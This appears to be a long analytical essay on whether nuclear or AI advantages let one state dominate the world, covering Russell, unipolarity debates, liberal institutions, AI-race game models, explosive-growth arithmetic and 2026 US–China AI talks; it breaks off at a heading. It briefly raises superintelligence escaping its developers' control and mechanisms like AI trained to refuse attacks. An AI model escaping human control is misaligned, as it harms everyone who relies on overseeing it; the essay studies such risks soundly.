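Russell was wrong to think that two nuclear powers would necessarily fight. In 1951 he predicted that, unless something quite unforeseen happened, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. None of these had happened by 2000. Leaders on both sides came to see nuclear war as unwinnable, and nobody built a reliable defence against large numbers of missiles. Perhaps the world was also lucky, in which case Russell's fear was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight.

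A more immediate problem with his remedy was that if the Soviet Union had rejected the ultimatum, the United States would have had to fight the war that Harmon's committee described and then occupy the largest country in the world.

### Why the monopoly did not produce a world state

This outcome came about mostly because the United States had too few bombs to destroy the Soviet Union and too few soldiers to occupy it. By the time the United States had the 400 bombs its planners wanted, the Soviet Union had begun to build its own arsenal.

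But the small number of bombs was partly a choice. Many scientists left the weapons laboratories after the war, production was slow, and Truman kept defence budgets low. A government determined to rule the world would presumably have built bombs much faster and kept more of its wartime army. Truman told his defence secretary that he would use the bomb again if necessary but prayed he would never have to. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews gave a speech suggesting that the United States start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned it.

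This fits Walker's view that human scruples held the United States back, but it is not a very demanding test of those scruples, because the Americans would probably have lost Western Europe, at least for a time, if they had attacked the Soviet Union. We do not know whether they would have been so restrained if they could have disarmed Stalin in a week at little risk.

The expectation that the Soviet Union would catch up made Stalin less willing to accept American terms, since he had to hold out for only a few years. For the Americans it was, if anything, a reason to act sooner, as Russell saw. But US intelligence thought the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in 1953, so when the Soviets tested one in 1949, Washington lost several years in which it had expected to be safe. Expected catch-up therefore helps to explain why the Soviet Union refused international control, but not why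 the United States did not attack.

### American power after 1991

The American lead after the Cold War was much broader. In 2000 the United States produced about 30 per cent of the world's output at market exchange rates. China's economy was about an eighth the size of the American one, and Russia's about a fortieth. The United States accounted for more than a third of world military spending and was the only country that could send a large force to almost any part of the world. Brooks and Wohlforth write in *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023) that no country since the mid-seventeenth century had been so far ahead in military, economic and technological power at the same time.

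Even then, the United States was below the majority threshold, since other countries together produced more than twice as much. But Japan, Germany, Britain and France were its allies, and no coalition could have come close to matching it without at least some of them.

### Would balancing return?

Kenneth Waltz, who expected balances of power to form again after any disruption, predicted in the early 1990s that Japan, Germany and China would become great powers. Christopher Layne made a similar forecast in his 1993 article *The Unipolar Illusion*. According to Tourangbam (2025), in *Multipolar illusions and tragedy of new great power politics*, Layne argued that American dominance was temporary and that competitors would eventually rise.

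Layne expected several great powers to emerge by about 2010. He thought some countries would grow faster than the United States and that American dominance would give them a reason to turn their wealth into military power. He pointed to the rise of England and Austria against Louis XIV's France, and of Germany, Japan and the United States during Britain's long lead in the nineteenth century.

Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued instead that unipolarity was durable and peaceful. Other states balance against a leader with a small lead, but a large enough lead makes balancing too dangerous. Suppose the leader has 40 per cent of all power and four others have 20, 15, 15 and 10. Together the four have more than the leader, but the two strongest have only 35 per cent. If those two allied, they would be in danger until a third state joined them, so no state wants to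 go first.

Wohlforth also thought geography favoured the United States. Earlier coalitions had formed against land powers, but the United States is an ocean away from the other great powers. China, Russia, Japan and India are close to one another, so if one of them armed heavily enough to challenge the United States, its neighbours would probably feel threatened first and turn to Washington for help.

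Wohlforth's argument is partly true by definition. If other states are able to balance against the leading state, he no longer regards the system as unipolar, so successful balancing could never happen under unipolarity. His more useful claim is about how long a very large lead would last. He considered three ways it could end: an opposing alliance, the unification of a region such as Europe, or faster growth elsewhere. He thought none of them was likely to change the system soon.

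Nuclear weapons may also give other major powers less need to balance against a much stronger state, as Nuno Monteiro argued in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014). A country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons does not need to match the leader's army to survive, so it can let the leader stay ahead militarily and concentrate on growing richer. But if the leader tries to hold back that country's economy, the country has more reason to start competing militarily, because it may doubt that its nuclear weapons will keep it safe in the long run.

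Smaller countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a strong protector are much less secure. Monteiro therefore did not expect unipolarity to be peaceful, and between 1991 and 2003 the United States did go to war with Serbia, with Afghanistan and twice with Iraq. These wars gave other countries a reason to want the bomb, and North Korea tested one in 2006.

The first two decades did not go as Waltz and Layne had predicted. Germany and Japan remained American allies without nuclear weapons. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, France, Germany and Russia objected strongly, but they did not form a military alliance against it. The Hoover Institution attributes the early lack of resistance to similarities between the United States and Europe, turmoil in Russia, and China's focus on its economy. Others, such as the American scholar G. John Ikenberry, emphasise the institutions through which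 the United States limited its own power.

These explanations are hard to separate because nearly all of them predict that Germany and Japan would do little. Monteiro's argument about nuclear safety fits Russia and China better than it fits Germany and Japan, which relied on an American promise to defend them.

### China's rise

Only one competitor, China, eventually appeared, and it did so later than Layne predicted. According to *The Multipolar Delusion* (Mohan, 2026), China's economy is now about two-thirds the size of the American one, which implies that it has grown about 7 percentage points a year faster since 2000, measured at market exchange rates. China grew mostly by trading with the United States and its allies, and for much of this time it spent little on matching American forces.

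China's growth made it a rival before any coalition had formed, which supports Layne's point about unequal growth more than Waltz's expectation that states would balance. This also shows that Wohlforth was right about the difficulty of balancing in the short run, but perhaps wrong about how long unipolarity would last.

The growth of China's nuclear forces is roughly consistent with Monteiro's theory. For decades China kept a small arsenal, even as its economy grew rapidly. Mohan reports an estimate that the arsenal has tripled since 2020, after the United States had begun to restrict Chinese trade and technology. But a richer country can also afford more weapons, so the timing is not strong evidence.

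### Has unipolarity ended?

Scholars still disagree about how many great powers there are and, as the Munich Security Conference points out, about what makes a state a great power. In 2023 Brooks and Wohlforth argued that the world was still unipolar. Shifrinson (2023), in *The Long Unipolar Moment*, replied that great powers have never had to be equal. Austria-Hungary and the Soviet Union were much weaker than the leading states of their time, but everyone had to take them into account in peace and war. In the same exchange, Anne-Marie Slaughter complained that Brooks and Wohlforth had left out the European Union, whose combined economy was nearly as large as China's.

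Lind (2024), in *Back to Bipolarity*, tested claims like Shifrinson's against historical data. She compared the states that scholars generally regard as great powers between 1820 and 1990 with the strongest state of their time. Their economies were typically 17 to 45 per cent as large as the leader's. The Soviet Union reached only about 44 per cent of American output at its peak, yet it kept up a dangerous rivalry for decades. China's output is now 130 per cent of America's, after adjusting for China's lower prices. China spends only 32 per cent as much as the United States on its armed forces, but that is within the historical range for great powers. Lind concludes that the world has two great powers, a view she repeats in *The Multipolar Mirage* (2025).

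Mohan reaches a different answer because he defines a great power of the first rank more strictly. It must be able to fight anywhere in the world, lead in technology, hold together a network of alliances and provide for other countries' needs. Only the United States can do all this. He points out that the European Union, Japan and South Korea largely accepted American tariffs in 2025. China did not, and its limits on exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need, led the United States to negotiate. The tariff dispute seems to show the limits of American power at least as much as its extent.

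In *The Unipolar Delusion*, Gvalia and Lebanidze (2026) argue that unipolarity is over and that the United States has failed to adjust. Their main example is the war that it and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. American forces destroyed many of their targets, but Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, and the June agreement left the wider conflict unresolved. The war is weaker evidence than it seems, because the United States also failed to control Iraq and Afghanistan when hardly anyone doubted that the world was unipolar.

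Opinion was still divided in September 2026. Yu (2026), in *America, China and the Evolving New World Order*, described the United States as the most powerful country and China as making room for alternatives to American leadership. Tan (2026), in *A bipolar world is taking shape*, thought China's rise had brought a two-power system closer.

The two sides largely accept the same figures and mostly disagree about which standard to apply. Lind's standard matters more than Mohan's for the question of a world state. A country can keep its independence without bases on every continent, and China is clearly strong enough to fight the United States if the Americans try to impose their rule.

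### Stopping a rival in 2000

Participants in a 2026 online discussion argued about whether the United States could have settled an AI race at the height of unipolarity. One thought Russell would have been right if he had predicted a unipolar world by 2000 rather than a world government. Another replied that the United States would still have struggled to stop a Chinese AI programme by force in 2000, because China had nuclear weapons and an American attack might have drawn in Russia. They also thought a ban on dangerous AI might need to last for centuries, and that American dominance was too short-lived to enforce one.

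The record of nuclear programmes mostly supports the sceptic. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964 but did not, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The Clinton administration considered bombing a North Korean reactor in 1994 but held back, partly because a war could have devastated Seoul. North Korea later built nuclear weapons, although it was far weaker than the United States.

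The United States could, however, have slowed a Chinese AI programme in 2000 without attacking anyone. China then depended heavily on foreign companies for advanced chips and the machines to make them, and most of those companies were in countries allied with the United States. Restricting these supplies might have delayed the programme by several years, but probably wouldn't have given the United States the permanent control that a world state would need.

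### How an AI lead would compare

Like the atomic monopoly, a lead in AI could appear quickly and alarm everyone who did not share it. Stalin reacted to Hiroshima within weeks, and spies helped his scientists copy the American design. Rivals might steal an AI model even more easily, but they would still need enough computing power to run it, just as the Soviet Union needed uranium and plutonium as well as a design.

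The bomb could do little except destroy. It could not occupy Moscow, find hidden factories or build more bombs. An AI system that was good at research, manufacturing and controlling robots might help with all three. The Harmon Report's conclusion that somebody must still fight on the ground would be less relevant the more of that fighting machines could do.

The breadth of an AI lead might be more like that of American power in the 1990s, but other countries would probably react differently. The United States became the only superpower because its rival collapsed, and most of the richest countries had already been its allies for decades. A country that won an AI race would have overtaken rivals that were still intact and had been preparing for the worst. They would have more reason to balance against the leader than Germany or Japan had to balance against the United States in 1991. They would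 also have nuclear weapons, which no other country had in 1945, so the leader would first have to deal with their ability to retaliate.

America's lead did not help it get much further ahead in either period. Having atomic bombs did not help the Americans invent better ones much faster, and being the richest country in 2000 did not stop China from growing faster than the United States. In an intelligence explosion, the leader might pull further ahead each year. Its rivals could no longer wait, as Stalin did, and the weaker side would feel the pressure to act early that Russell felt in the 1940s.

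## Institutions and restraint, the liberal rebuttal

Bertrand Russell expected the rivalry of the late 1940s to end in atomic war unless a world government prevented it. Liberals think sovereign states can make war with one another very unlikely through common institutions, trade and democratic government. If they are right, a system of states with no world government can become safe enough to keep.

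### Kant's federation of free states

In his 1795 essay *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Immanuel Kant accepted much of the case for a world state. He argued that states without a common law are always in danger of war, because each judges its own quarrels. He nevertheless recommended a federation whose members would promise not to fight one another but would not submit to enforceable laws.

One of Kant's reasons for opposing a world state was sovereignty. People in a state of nature have no laws, so others may compel them to accept some. But a state already has a constitution, and he thought nobody had the right to force it under another. He also found it contradictory for a law between nations to turn them all into one nation. That would be a good objection to conquest, but it doesn't show why states should not merge by agreement.

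Kant also thought that laws lose their force as a state grows, so a world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse. Modern communications have weakened the point about size, but Fang argues in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* that Kant's fear of despotism does not depend on it. Kant relied on public criticism to restrain rulers, and people lose interest in politics that seems remote from their lives. Technology may help a government run a larger territory without making its citizens care more about distant decisions. Rulers also usually have more money and motive than citizens to exploit new technology.

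A world government would have no foreign competitors. Kant believed that the danger of war restrained despots, because a strong state needs wealth and people produce little of it without some freedom. A world ruler could let the economy stagnate without fearing invasion. A successful federation would also remove some of this pressure, though its members would still compete for trade.

Kant called a league of states a substitute for a world republic, which he thought correct in theory but unacceptable to existing states. Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, therefore disputes the standard view that Kant rejected a world federation, and treats it as his ideal. On that reading, Kant gives less support to liberals who want to stop at a league.

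### Institutions that outlast a leader

Robert Keohane, an American political scientist, gave the best-known modern account of why selfish states keep their promises in *After Hegemony* (1984). He accepted the realist assumption that states pursue their own interests with no authority above them. But he thought cooperation on trade and money could continue as American dominance declined, although many scholars then expected it to unravel. He argued that institutions make agreements easier to reach and to monitor. They are hard to create but fairly easy to maintain, so states may keep an institution that they could not have built without a hegemon.

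Suppose two states each gain 3 a year while both keep an agreement. A state that secretly cheats gets 5 a year, but once the other finds out, cooperation ends and each gets 1. If discovery takes one year, the cheater gains an extra 2 and then loses 2 in every later year. If discovery takes five years, it gains an extra 10, and cheating leaves it worse off only after more than five years of lost cooperation. Inspections and regular reports can speed up discovery, so they can support an agreement even when the inspectors cannot punish anyone.

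The International Monetary Fund outlasted its original purpose. Governments created it in 1944 to manage a system of fixed exchange rates based on the dollar. The United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971, and the system collapsed within two years. Members kept the Fund and gave it other work, such as lending to countries in debt crises. But the United States remained the world's largest economy, so this does not show that the Fund could survive if the country lost that position.

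According to Jebari and Adler, Keohane also thought that institutions influence states through reputation, ideas and national legislation. A government that has written a treaty into domestic law may have to defy its own courts to break it. All these restraints are weaker if a government expects soon to be too powerful for other states to punish, because it then has little to lose if they stop cooperating with it.

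### Trade and democracy

Trade can reduce what a government would gain from war. Fighting cuts a country off from suppliers and customers, and a conqueror may get little from an economy whose most skilled workers flee. Jebari and Adler report that world trade grew from about 25 per cent of world output in 1972 to 63 per cent in 2022. They expect deeper trade to create demand for common rules and courts.

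However, Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. Dependence can even encourage war if a government fears losing its supplies. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until the Americans cut off sales in 1941, and it attacked them a few months later. So trade probably restrains governments best when they expect it to continue.

Democracy restrains war partly through voters, who bear much of the burden of war and can remove leaders who start one. Open debate also helps foreigners judge whether a democracy's promises are sincere. Democracies have rarely fought one another, but they have often fought other kinds of state, so this route to peace requires nearly every great power to become democratic. The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in 1992 that liberal democracy was likely to spread because it satisfied human needs better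 than its rivals. China has since become a great power without adopting it, so shared democracy cannot restrain the United States and China, the two countries that currently lead in AI.

### A leading state that binds itself

G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) explains why even a dominant state might accept limits on its power. A state that has just won a great war can impose harsh terms, but its lead will probably shrink, and other states may resist or take revenge. It may do better to accept institutions that limit what it can do to them and give them a voice in common decisions. In return, they accept its leadership and rules that mostly suit it. If the institutions last, they will protect its interests after its power has declined.

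The United States did something like this after 1945. It helped to create the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. It gave Western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan and asked the recipients to plan their recovery together. Through NATO, it promised to defend its allies there. It sometimes showed real restraint. When France left NATO's military command in 1966 and told American troops to leave, the United States withdrew them. By contrast, the Soviet Union sent tanks into Czechoslovakia two years later when that country's communist government tried to reform.

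The realist John Mearsheimer replies, in Jebari and Adler's summary, that institutions reflect the interests of powerful states rather than shaping them. Five victors of the Second World War hold vetoes on the Security Council, and the United States alone has enough votes in the International Monetary Fund to block major changes. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's authorisation. From 2017 it also blocked the appointment of judges to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which could no longer hear cases by the end of 2019.

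A dispute over steel supports both sides. President George W. Bush imposed tariffs on imported steel in 2002. The World Trade Organization ruled against them the next year, the European Union prepared to retaliate, and Bush removed them. The ruling mattered because it gave the Europeans the right to retaliate, but their large market made the threat serious. A small country with the same ruling would probably have had much less effect.

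### The European Union

The European Union is the best example for the liberal argument. France and Germany fought each other in 1870, 1914 and 1940. In 1951 they and four neighbours agreed to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. The French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, had said that this would make war between France and Germany "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible", because neither country could secretly use those industries to arm itself. Today hardly anyone in either country expects another war between them.

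The Union can also enforce some rules without soldiers. In 2021 its highest court ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for failing to suspend a disciplinary body for judges. When Poland did not pay, the European Commission deducted the money from Poland's European funds. Being able to withhold funds gave the Union considerable leverage, but only because Poland wanted to remain a member and receive the rest of the money.

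Realists can explain much of Europe's peace without the European Union. American troops protected Western Europe, the Soviet Union gave it a common enemy, and Britain and France acquired nuclear weapons. Mearsheimer predicted in 1990 that great-power rivalry would return to Europe if the superpowers withdrew. It has not returned between France and Germany, but the Americans never left, so his prediction remains largely untested. Institutions, trade, democracy and American protection all grew at about the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects using the history of one continent.

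### A union of states and a world state

Jebari and Adler argue that realism, constructivism and liberalism all lead to a "world system of governance". By this they mean institutions that greatly reduce the risk of war between states, settle disputes with an authority that members regard as legitimate, and make global cooperation much easier. A world state would qualify, but so would a close union of sovereign states. They are mainly interested in human extinction, which they think such a system would make less likely by ending arms races and helping governments act together against dangers such as pandemics.

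They take the realist argument from Deudney's work on mutual restraints on nuclear weapons and the constructivist one from Wendt. Their liberal argument is that trade, institutions and democracy reinforce one another until conflict becomes virtually impossible. They expect all this to happen within a few centuries, partly because trade has grown and governments have created new bodies such as the International Criminal Court.

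The agreement between the three schools is less impressive than it sounds. Waltz and Mearsheimer, also realists, expect anarchy to continue. Jebari and Adler answer Mearsheimer's claim that oceans prevent global domination, but they leave his objection to institutions to other liberals. Their category is also broad enough to include outcomes that its supporters consider incompatible. Deudney wants to prevent a single government from controlling the weapons, while Wendt thinks recognition is insecure without an authority that can compel its members.

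They call the liberal outcome equivalent, with some adjustments, to a world state. That may be reasonable for their purpose, because if war were almost impossible, the risk of extinction might be about as low under either arrangement. But a union of sovereign states would still be anarchy.

The difference becomes clear when a member wants to leave. Britain left the European Union in 2020 with its army and nuclear weapons, and nobody tried to stop it by force. When eleven southern states tried to leave the United States in 1860 and 1861, the federal government fought a war to keep them. Peace in a world union of sovereign states would depend on every powerful member wanting to stay.

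A union could become a world state without merging its members' armies, since Wendt allows national forces to enforce common decisions. But its members would have to give up the right to leave and the right to decide for themselves when to use force. The European Union requires neither, and its treaties leave national security to each member. If a world union made war almost impossible while its members kept both rights, they would have little reason to give them up, so the union's success would count against Wendt's prediction.

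### What an AI lead does to self-restraint

In Ikenberry's account, a leading state accepts limits on its own power because it needs willing partners and expects its lead to shrink. After 1945 the United States needed foreign bases, allied soldiers and prosperous customers. If AI systems could do most of the work of soldiers, scientists and factory workers, a leading state would need other countries much less. If AI also kept widening its lead, the state would have no decline to prepare for.

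*Demonstrating Restraint* considers how the United States could promise not to threaten other countries' survival even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. The immediate purpose would be to stop a frightened rival from attacking before the United States gained that advantage. But an aggressive government would make the same promise, wait until it was strong enough, and then break it.

Suppose such a government promises not to use its advantage against a rival. If breaking the promise would gain it 100 and lose it 20 in reputation, it would still be 80 better off. In the model in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a promise backed by a later penalty can work only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain. Spending 20 in advance to show goodwill does not help, because the money is gone whether or not the government keeps its promise, and an aggressive government would also willingly spend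 it to avoid an early attack.

Reputational damage is an especially weak penalty here. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Other governments could normally respond by refusing future cooperation, but a state with a decisive advantage might "outgrow the international system entirely". Even a rival that trusted the current president would have to worry that great power would change that president's intentions, or that the next president would have different ones.

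The leading state could create a larger penalty for itself by putting something valuable under another country's control. The United States, for example, could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. This is more likely to work than a promise alone, because it gives others some physical power over the leader. But the leader might capture the chips or build so many more that it no longer cared about losing them.

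*Demonstrating Restraint* also discusses ways to make an attack technically difficult:

- Developers could build AI systems without certain dangerous abilities, or train them to refuse orders to attack another country's sovereignty.
- Engineers could design weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks, or that stop working outside a certain area.
- An automatic mechanism could disable important data centres or weapons if it detected an American first strike.

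Rivals would have to verify that these restrictions worked and that the United States had no secret systems without them. They would also need assurance that a restricted AI would not help design an unrestricted successor. If the mechanisms were automatic, someone could also deceive their sensors. A simple geographical limit is easier to check than a rule that requires a machine to decide who started a war.

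Some modest steps are possible now. The United States could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that describe how its AI systems should behave, and Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. These steps would not stop a determined government, but they might make a rival feel safe enough not to attack if it already doubted that a decisive advantage was possible or that the United States would abuse it.

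That could prevent a war during the race but still allow domination afterwards. For restraint to last, other countries would probably need real control over something the leader could not replace, perhaps through a multilateral AGI project. The leader would also have to accept this while it still needed those countries.

### When a pause serves both sides

A leading state may also hold back because superintelligence could escape its control and harm everyone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Pausing is slower but safe. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it does, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe for both.

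The choice depends on how far ahead one state is, how much better winning is than losing, how uncertain the race is, and how bad a catastrophe would be. Different combinations of these factors produce four possible worlds.

In "Preemption", both states race because they fear losing more than they fear catastrophe. In "Trust", each does what it expects the other to do. In "Safe Harmony", both pause. In "Subversion", the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the weaker state races because that is its only chance of overtaking the leader.

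The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give the following thresholds for two equally capable states. Each threshold is how bad a catastrophe must be, as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely.

| Conditions | A joint pause is stable above | Pausing alone is worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, little uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
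| Loser keeps 30 per cent of the benefit, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Under the conditions in the top row, a government will race if it thinks catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good. If it thinks catastrophe is five times as bad, it will pause only if it trusts its rival to pause too. If it thinks catastrophe is ten times as bad, it will pause whatever its rival does.

These results change when one state has a lead. Suppose the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. As before, there is little uncertainty and the loser gets nothing. The leader will pause, even if its rival races, once catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The weaker state will keep racing until that ratio reaches about 3.6. Between the two ratios, it is rational for the leader to pause, but its rival still races and the leader's chance of winning falls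 to 62 per cent.

These results weaken the claim that states must race. They also show why the prospect of a decisive strategic advantage harms cooperation so much, since it raises the reward for winning and leaves less for the loser. Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more plausible because experts, voters and governments increasingly take the danger seriously. But in the model, a pause depends on governments fearing catastrophe more than defeat, and public concern is only indirect evidence that they do.

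The model also makes a pause look easier than it would be. When both states pause, one still eventually wins safely, so the "moratorium" is closer to slow, careful development than to a lasting ban. Each state chooses only once, and the model leaves out the problem of verifying what the other is doing. Fear of catastrophe could also push the leading state towards domination if it trusts only itself to build superintelligence safely.

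### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The two countries took small steps towards cooperation in late 2026. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

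The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, but this was President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) match closely, except that the Chinese one uses "AI". Both governments promised to exchange views, but neither promised to limit the systems it builds.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but did not settle on a definition. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

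Bessent described this understanding in a CNBC interview. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. A human could be "involved" by approving every strike or merely by switching on a system that then chose its own targets. Each country would also find it hard to check what happened inside the other's command centres. The dispute over AI chips continued, and the United States had tightened its export restrictions just before the meeting.

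A channel for incidents could still be useful in the way Keohane describes, by helping to stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but took another nine years to agree on the first limits on their long-range missiles. A rapid advance in AI might leave governments much less time to reach such agreements.

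## How AI could lift one state above all others combined

Most arguments for AI dominance start from the possibility that AI systems will begin to improve themselves quickly, which would also leave governments the least time to reach agreements. AI would speed up AI research, then research and industry in general, and finally the design and production of weapons, until the leading state had a decisive strategic advantage. A country could complete any of these steps and still fail at the next.

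### From AI research to weapons

Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He described the speed of AI progress as the effort put into improving a system divided by the difficulty of improving it. At first, human researchers supply the effort. Once AI does most of the research, each improvement adds to the effort, so progress accelerates unless the difficulty grows just as fast.

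Bostrom argues that the number of winners depends on how long this takeoff lasts compared with the gap between competitors. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States, but the United States launched a satellite less than four months after the Soviet Union. If AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence in a few days, a competitor four months behind would miss the whole takeoff. If it took ten years, several competitors would go through it at the same time.

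Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this reasoning to the United States and China in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AGI was plausible by 2027, and that many millions of copies could then work as AI researchers and do a decade's work on algorithms in a year or less. At ten times the old pace, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of earlier progress. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes his conclusion that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

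Aschenbrenner expected robots and automated factories to follow, and then superhuman hacking, billions of drones and thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He cited the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of perhaps 20 or 30 years destroyed much of the Iraqi army and lost few of its own soldiers. He thought an AI-led military could defeat even nuclear-armed rivals, which is the most disputed part of his argument.

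He expected that once the United States was clearly ahead, it would promise not to interfere in other countries' affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and they would accept limits on building it themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has similarly hoped for an "eternal 1991" in which democracies keep the upper hand. In both cases the leader would be a very strong hegemon, but the others would remain separate states.

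### The arithmetic of outgrowing everyone

A country could also pass the majority threshold through economic growth alone. Suppose the leader produces a share s of world output and grows at a continuous rate g, while everyone else grows at h. After t years the leader's output is proportional to s·e^(gt) and everyone else's to (1 − s)·e^(ht). The two are equal when

t = ln((1 − s) / s) / (g − h).

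The United States produces about 26 per cent of world output, so the numerator is about 1.05. The result then depends on the difference in growth rates.

| Leader's growth | Growth elsewhere | Years until the leader produces half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 52 |
| 10% | 3% | 15 |
| 30% | 3% | 3.9 |
| 30% | 20% | 10.5 |

Growth at a continuous rate of 30 per cent amounts to about 35 per cent a year. China's economy grew by roughly 10 per cent a year for three decades, which was exceptional. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* calls global growth of 30 per cent a year unprecedented, and judges it plausible by 2100 but far from certain.

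The formula also assumes that the rest of the world never matches the leader's growth rate. If other countries start growing at 30 per cent four months after the leader does, the leader's share rises only from 26 to 28 per cent. With a delay of two years, it reaches 38 per cent. For its share to pass half, the leader must be the only country growing that fast for almost four years.

Physical resources also limit the leader's growth. Growing at 30 per cent a year against 3 per cent elsewhere, the leader would need about 21 years to produce 99 per cent of world output, and its economy would then be more than 500 times its present size. It would need vastly more energy and metal, or ways to produce each unit of value with much less of both. The formula also leaves out trade, and it measures output, which a country must still turn into usable force.

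### Growth that feeds on itself

Forethought argues that the gap in growth rates could widen by itself. Today a country can't quickly turn extra income into more workers. With AGI and robots it could, and the new workers would produce more income to spend on still more workers. The growth rate would then rise with the size of the economy.

Suppose one trading bloc has an output of 60 and grows at 6 per cent a year, while another has 40 and grows at 4 per cent, and each bloc's growth rate rises in proportion to its output. After ten years they produce 150 and 67. After fifteen they produce 600 and 100, and after sixteen and a half, 6,000 and 118, so the larger bloc has 98 per cent of the total. The equation gives infinite output soon afterwards, so it must stop being true before then, but it shows how a moderate lead could become an overwhelming one.

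Trade makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. If the United States had 25 per cent of world output and the other countries traded freely among themselves, they would be the larger bloc and would outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output, or allies who bring it above half. The United States and its allies already have that much. Forethought thinks the United States might get there alone, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. An eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's would give the United States roughly 70 per cent. But Britain started from a tiny share, and even at its peak produced only about a tenth of the world's output.

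No country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips require machines made only by the Dutch company ASML, and a country that suddenly stopped trading would have to redevelop much of ASML's expertise. Forethought suggests that an end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output by two-thirds, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. A leader whose economy doubled every year could recover quickly, but its voters might not accept the temporary loss, particularly if the only gain was a larger share of the world economy.

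Forethought thinks the most serious objection is that other countries would copy the leading state's technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn most by helping to run factories in places like Germany. German firms would then learn to build the new robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that its own companies badly wanted to make. Forethought thinks the government might do so as part of an alliance against authoritarian countries, or after a small group had seized power in the United States.

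A reader of Forethought's essay replied that leaks would become rare once AIs did the research, because no human would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. That would protect research methods better than products, since a rival could still buy a robot and take it apart.

If one country got far ahead, it might make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Even a company might conceivably outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, so a company that started with $1 trillion would need nine doublings to exceed it. At one doubling a year, Forethought's estimate for the period just after AGI, that would take nine years, and governments would probably intervene before then.

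### When a lead lasts and when it fades

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study, models two blocs that compete over AGI. The gap in their income per head depends on their capital, on the quality of their technology, and on deployment, meaning how much useful work each bloc gets from AI:

income gap = 0.3 × capital gap + 0.7 × (technology gap + deployment gap)

Each gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the leader and the follower. If the leader has technology twice as good and twice as much effective labour per person, counting both humans and AI, its income per head is about 2.6 times the follower's. If investors then give it capital in proportion to its income, its income per head rises to four times the follower's.

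The gaps shrink as the follower copies and invests. They widen if better AI speeds up AI research, if the leader learns how to improve AI by using it, or if the leader spends its extra income on more hardware. Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen strengths for these effects. The blocs converged in about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

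These shares depend heavily on the range of assumptions, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew the effect of a technology lead on its own growth evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so in about five-eighths of the runs AI progress sped up further progress from the start. Of those 2,500 or so runs, 1,942 (78 per cent) ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with 82 (about 5 per cent) of the other 1,500. The length of the initial lead mattered much less. Where capital moved quickly, extending the lead from three months to two years raised the share of hundredfold gaps from 46 to 62 per cent.

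The central question is whether AI speeds up AI research enough to give one state such a lead, and that cannot be determined from the model. The model does suggest that rivals would have some time to respond, since a hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to appear even with self-improving AI. But if the follower waited until the gap was fivefold before obstructing the leader's research and hardware, even strong measures prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12 per cent of cases with self-improving AI, compared with 93 per cent of cases without it. Sytsma leaves out alliances and war, and stresses that economic dominance does not by itself enable a country to coerce others.

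### How large the leads are

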